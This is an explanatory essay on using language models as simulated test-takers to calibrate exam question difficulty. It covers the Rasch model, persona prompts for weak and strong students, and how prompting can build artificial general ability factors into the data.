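An exam question has a right answer, so a researcher can check whether a model told to be a weak student does badly. This interests organisations that write tests, which need to know how hard a new question is before they use it and usually find out by trying it on people. PISA, an international survey of school pupils, needs 250 to 750 respondents per question in each country, according to *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (Liu, Bhandari and Pardos, 2024). A simulated examinee is a row of answers from a model told to take a test at a stated level of skill, and with many models a hundred such examinees cost a few dollars at most. Tables of these answers, marked right or wrong, also seem suited to testing whether a single model has a general ability factor like the one researchers have found between models.

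### The Rasch model

Song and Hong fitted the Rasch model to self-ratings, but its basic form is for answers that are right or wrong:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a right answer, θ is the examinee's ability and b is the question's difficulty, with θ and b both measured in logits. An examinee has a 50% chance of answering correctly when θ equals b, a 73% chance when θ is one logit above b, and a 27% chance when θ is one logit below b.

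Software estimates the values of θ and b that make the observed answers most probable. To place simulated examinees on a human scale, the researcher first estimates each b from people's answers, then keeps those values fixed while estimating θ for the simulated examinees. The model gives each examinee a single θ, which assumes that the questions all measure the same ability, so fitting the model cannot show that they do.

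### How a model plays a weak student

Researchers have tried several ways of prompting a model to simulate an examinee of a given ability. Some prompts state the ability as a number, such as θ = −1.5. This had almost no effect on models without special training, according to the review of earlier work in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Other prompts use a label such as "a below-average student", which doesn't specify what the student fails to understand. More detailed prompts describe a level of achievement or list the skills that the student has and lacks.

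*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 631 multiple-choice maths questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme that publishes how many pupils answer each question correctly. The prompt described one of the programme's four achievement levels and told the model to forget that it was an AI and answer as a pupil at that level. A simulated class had 300 pupils, with 75 at the lowest level, 105 at the next, 75 at the third and 45 at the highest. The model answered each question separately.

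The shares of correct answers in the simulated classes correlated with those in real classes at up to 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. These figures combine the three best-performing models, which were apparently chosen using the same questions, so they are probably a little too high. On 150 questions from a UK dataset, one of the three models reached a correlation of only 0.31. Asking a model directly what percentage of pupils would answer correctly gave correlations near zero, the reverse of Jang's result for surveys.

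The simulated pupils were less realistic in their mistakes. Their most common wrong answer matched that of real pupils on 31% to 47% of questions, compared with the 20% to 25% that guessing would give.

Simulated answers are also not always the best way to predict difficulty. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had 13 models answer questions from two US medical licensing exams. Asking a model which of two questions was harder predicted difficulty modestly better than these answers did.

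Good difficulty estimates don't show whether abilities are correlated. In the Rasch model, the order of the difficulties depends only on how many examinees get each question right. If a researcher shuffled each question's column of the table separately, the order would stay the same but the correlations between questions would disappear. Acquaye's high correlations are therefore compatible with any number of factors, including none.

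### Too accurate and too similar

In 2024, Liu and colleagues gave each of six models 20 college algebra questions 150 times and compared the models with American students. They didn't ask the models to play students of different levels. The standard deviation of ability was 0.29 to 0.58 within each model and 0.98 among the students, so no single model covered the human range. Each prompt contained all 20 questions. When the researchers asked one question at a time, GPT-3.5 gave degenerate results.

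Despite the narrow spread, the question difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers correlated with the human difficulties at 0.83. This fits the point about shuffling, since a population can rank questions accurately by difficulty without resembling people in any other way.

Prompting a model to act less able often fails to lower its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, kept 99.0% accuracy across personas, and another in which strong models scored at the 95th to 99th percentile of American pupils. Xiong and colleagues report that more than 20 models did not reliably perform at low, average or high proficiency when told to, and that the most capable models were the worst at performing below their actual ability.

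*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) ran a related test with ratings instead of exam questions. The prompt stated that the simulated person had never heard of a particular item. The models still rated the real item above its matched counterpart more often than below it, by 17.6 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues had more success with lists of skills. They used 15 fraction problems that 536 American pupils had answered, and divided the knowledge needed to solve them into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. Each prompt stated which skills a pupil had mastered. Five skills give 32 possible profiles, and in one condition the researchers independently gave each skill a 50% chance of being mastered. The table compares this condition with a prompt that had no profile.

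| Model | SD of ability, no profile | SD, random profiles | Distinct answer sheets, no profile | Distinct sheets, random profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, thinking | 0.96 | 0.87 | 5 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, no thinking | 0.03 | 0.61 | 2 | 103 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 0.17 | 0.85 | 9 | 104 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 0.27 | 0.31 | 38 | 45 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 56 | 119 |
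| 536 pupils | 1.00 | | 267 | |

Without profiles, seven of the eight model set-ups had a standard deviation below 0.45. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a larger one, but its 536 answer sheets contained only five patterns of right and wrong answers, and 64% of the sheets were perfect. Researchers should therefore count the distinct patterns as well as measure the spread.

With profiles, each profile's average score correlated at 0.92 to 0.98 with the score expected of real pupils. One reason for caution is that the fraction problems have been public for decades, so the models may have seen them in training. Another is that the prompt told the model it was an experienced maths teacher and asked it to predict what a pupil would write. A wrong answer in this table is therefore a prediction of a pupil's mistake, and the model may have known the right answer throughout.

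### Whether weaker models make better students

Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models weaker at maths simulate students better. Gemma 2 9B solved 72% of the questions when answering as itself, and its simulated classes correlated with real ones at 0.61 to 0.74. Qwen2.5 32B solved 93%, and its correlations were 0.51 to 0.62. Their conclusion is plausible, since a model that struggles with a question doesn't have to simulate the difficulty.

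But the study's other models fit the conclusion less well. Llama 3 8B solved 81% and had the lowest correlations reported in detail, 0.42 to 0.44. Gemma 3 27B solved 83%, more than any other Gemma model in the study, and its correlations were 0.70 or above in every grade. The weaker models' advantage may be due as much to their being Gemma models as to their weakness.

Zhou's results suggest the opposite. The two Gemini models that reasoned before answering came closest to the human distribution of ability, and Mistral and Qwen were furthest from it. Even with all five skills marked as mastered, Qwen 3.5 27B performed only about as well as an average pupil. A weak model can make convincing mistakes, but it can't simulate a pupil who is better at maths than it is. The two studies also gave different instructions, and a strong model may need a list of missing skills before it can make suitable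 mistakes.

### Expert personas and accuracy

Researchers can also instruct a model to answer with more skill. If this worked, they could extend the range of simulated ability upward, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly discouraging for questions with right answers.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas on six models. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. The personas helped with tasks that depend on following instructions. On one safety test, a "safety monitor" persona raised refusals of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues conjecture that a persona makes the model attend more to instructions and recall facts less well.

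There is a similar trade-off on open-ended questions. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts with and without expert roles on 1,140 questions and found that the roles made answers deeper but less clear. The review in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) also describes persona effects that vary with the task and the model.

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024), expert personas did better the more closely their field matched the question, and closely matched experts beat the prompt without a persona in three of four subject groups. Mismatched personas may reduce accuracy less in newer models. *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (2025) tested models playing 18 characters on science questions. Its results suggest that GPT-4o mini separates a character's personality from its knowledge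 better than GPT-3.5 does, though GPT-4o mini still sometimes lost accuracy when playing an artist.

For a within-model population, the size of these effects matters more than their direction. The drop Hu reports, from 71.6% to 68.0%, is roughly 0.2 logits, whereas people typically differ by about 1 logit. Rows that differ only in expert titles will therefore have almost no spread in ability.

### What a narrow spread costs

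Reliability here depends on the ratio of the variance in true ability to the squared standard error. In the Rasch model, a question is most informative when the examinee has an even chance of answering it correctly, and 25 such questions give a standard error of 0.4. The table uses that standard error and four standard deviations of true ability, including the highest and lowest in Liu's study. The last column gives the correlation between right-or-wrong scores on two questions of average difficulty.

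| True SD of ability | Reliability | Correlation between two questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

The test is the same in every row of the table, so the loss of reliability comes entirely from the examinees' similarity. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the researcher would need about 156 questions instead of 25 to restore a reliability of 0.86. The correlations matter more for factor analysis. A true correlation of 0.04 is smaller than the chance variation in a table of 400 rows, so a factor is detectable only when many questions share it.

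Near-perfect accuracy makes this worse. If an examinee has a 99% chance on each of the 25 questions, the standard error rises from 0.4 to about 2, because an easy question hardly distinguishes a good examinee from a very good one. Many columns will also contain only right answers.

### General factors made by instruction

Researchers can increase the spread of scores by prompting some simulated examinees to act as weak students and others as strong ones, but this builds a general factor into the data.

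Suppose a test has 20 maths and 20 history questions. Half the simulated examinees are told to be weak students and answer 40% of the questions correctly. The other half are told to be strong students and answer 80% correctly. Each question has a fresh context, so within each half the answers are unrelated. The covariance between any two questions is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04, and their correlation is 0.04/0.24 = 0.17. The first principal component then has a variance of 7.5 out of 40, alpha is 0.89, and maths and history load equally on one factor, which reflects only whether the prompt said "weak" or "strong".

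Instructions that don't mention skill directly can do the same. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, average MMLU accuracy across models rose with the persona's education level, from high school to college to graduate school. A persona set that varies education will tend to produce a general factor across MMLU's subjects.

Zhou's second condition builds in a general factor in another way. The researchers sampled skill profiles at the rates found among the real pupils, a third of whom had mastered all five skills. Skills are correlated in that population, so they are also correlated in the simulated one, whatever the model does. The condition with independent skills avoids this problem, but the model answered all 15 problems in one response, so earlier answers could influence later ones. Zhou and colleagues leave checks of dimensionality to future work, as Liu and colleagues had.

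Dropping the instructions and relying on repeated sampling doesn't help, because answers from separate fresh contexts are independent and can't show any factor.

### A design without either fault

Nobody seems to have published a factor analysis of one model's right and wrong answers to individual questions. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* analysed single models, but used a questionnaire with no right answers. *Measured or Real?* (2026) has the closest design. It recorded whether each model answered each question correctly under 32 prompt configurations that differed in wording, option order and number of worked examples. Results from a single configuration were an unreliable measure of which questions are hard for a model, with a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model. So the prompt format changes which questions a model gets right. The study did not examine whether those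 changes are correlated across questions, and 32 configurations would be too few to find out.

A study of how a model portrays ability could assign skill separately for each subject. Fully crossing three skill levels over six subjects gives 729 profiles with uncorrelated skills. Each profile would answer ten questions per subject, with each question in a fresh context, for a total of 43,740 calls. The researcher would choose questions the model can answer and first confirm that a "weak in history" instruction lowers its history score.

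If the model follows each profile exactly, the analysis will show six factors and no correlation between subjects. A general factor can appear only if the stated level in one subject affects performance in others. Suppose each step down in a subject lowers the score by 20 percentage points in that subject and by 5 in every other. The true subject scores then correlate at 0.57, so even this modest spillover would be easy to detect. It would mean that the model portrays pupils who are weak in maths as weaker in every subject.

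To study the model's own ability, the researcher would leave skill out of the prompts. Each row would be a different combination of wording, option order and worked examples, and would keep that combination across all questions. The pool of combinations should be large enough for several hundred rows. The questions should be ones that the model gets right about half the time. If the service provides probabilities, the researcher should record the probability of the right option. In Xiong's data on the exam for physician assistants, that probability correlated with difficulty at up to 0.39, compared with at most 0.27 for right-or-wrong scores.

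A general factor in these rows would need one more check, because some prompts may suit the model better than others. Half the questions could be multiple-choice and half could require a short written answer. If the factor appears only among the multiple-choice questions, it reflects how the model handles answer options and their letters. If it covers both formats and all the subjects, it would be the first evidence that one model's successes on different subjects rise and fall together when no prompt assigns it an ability level.
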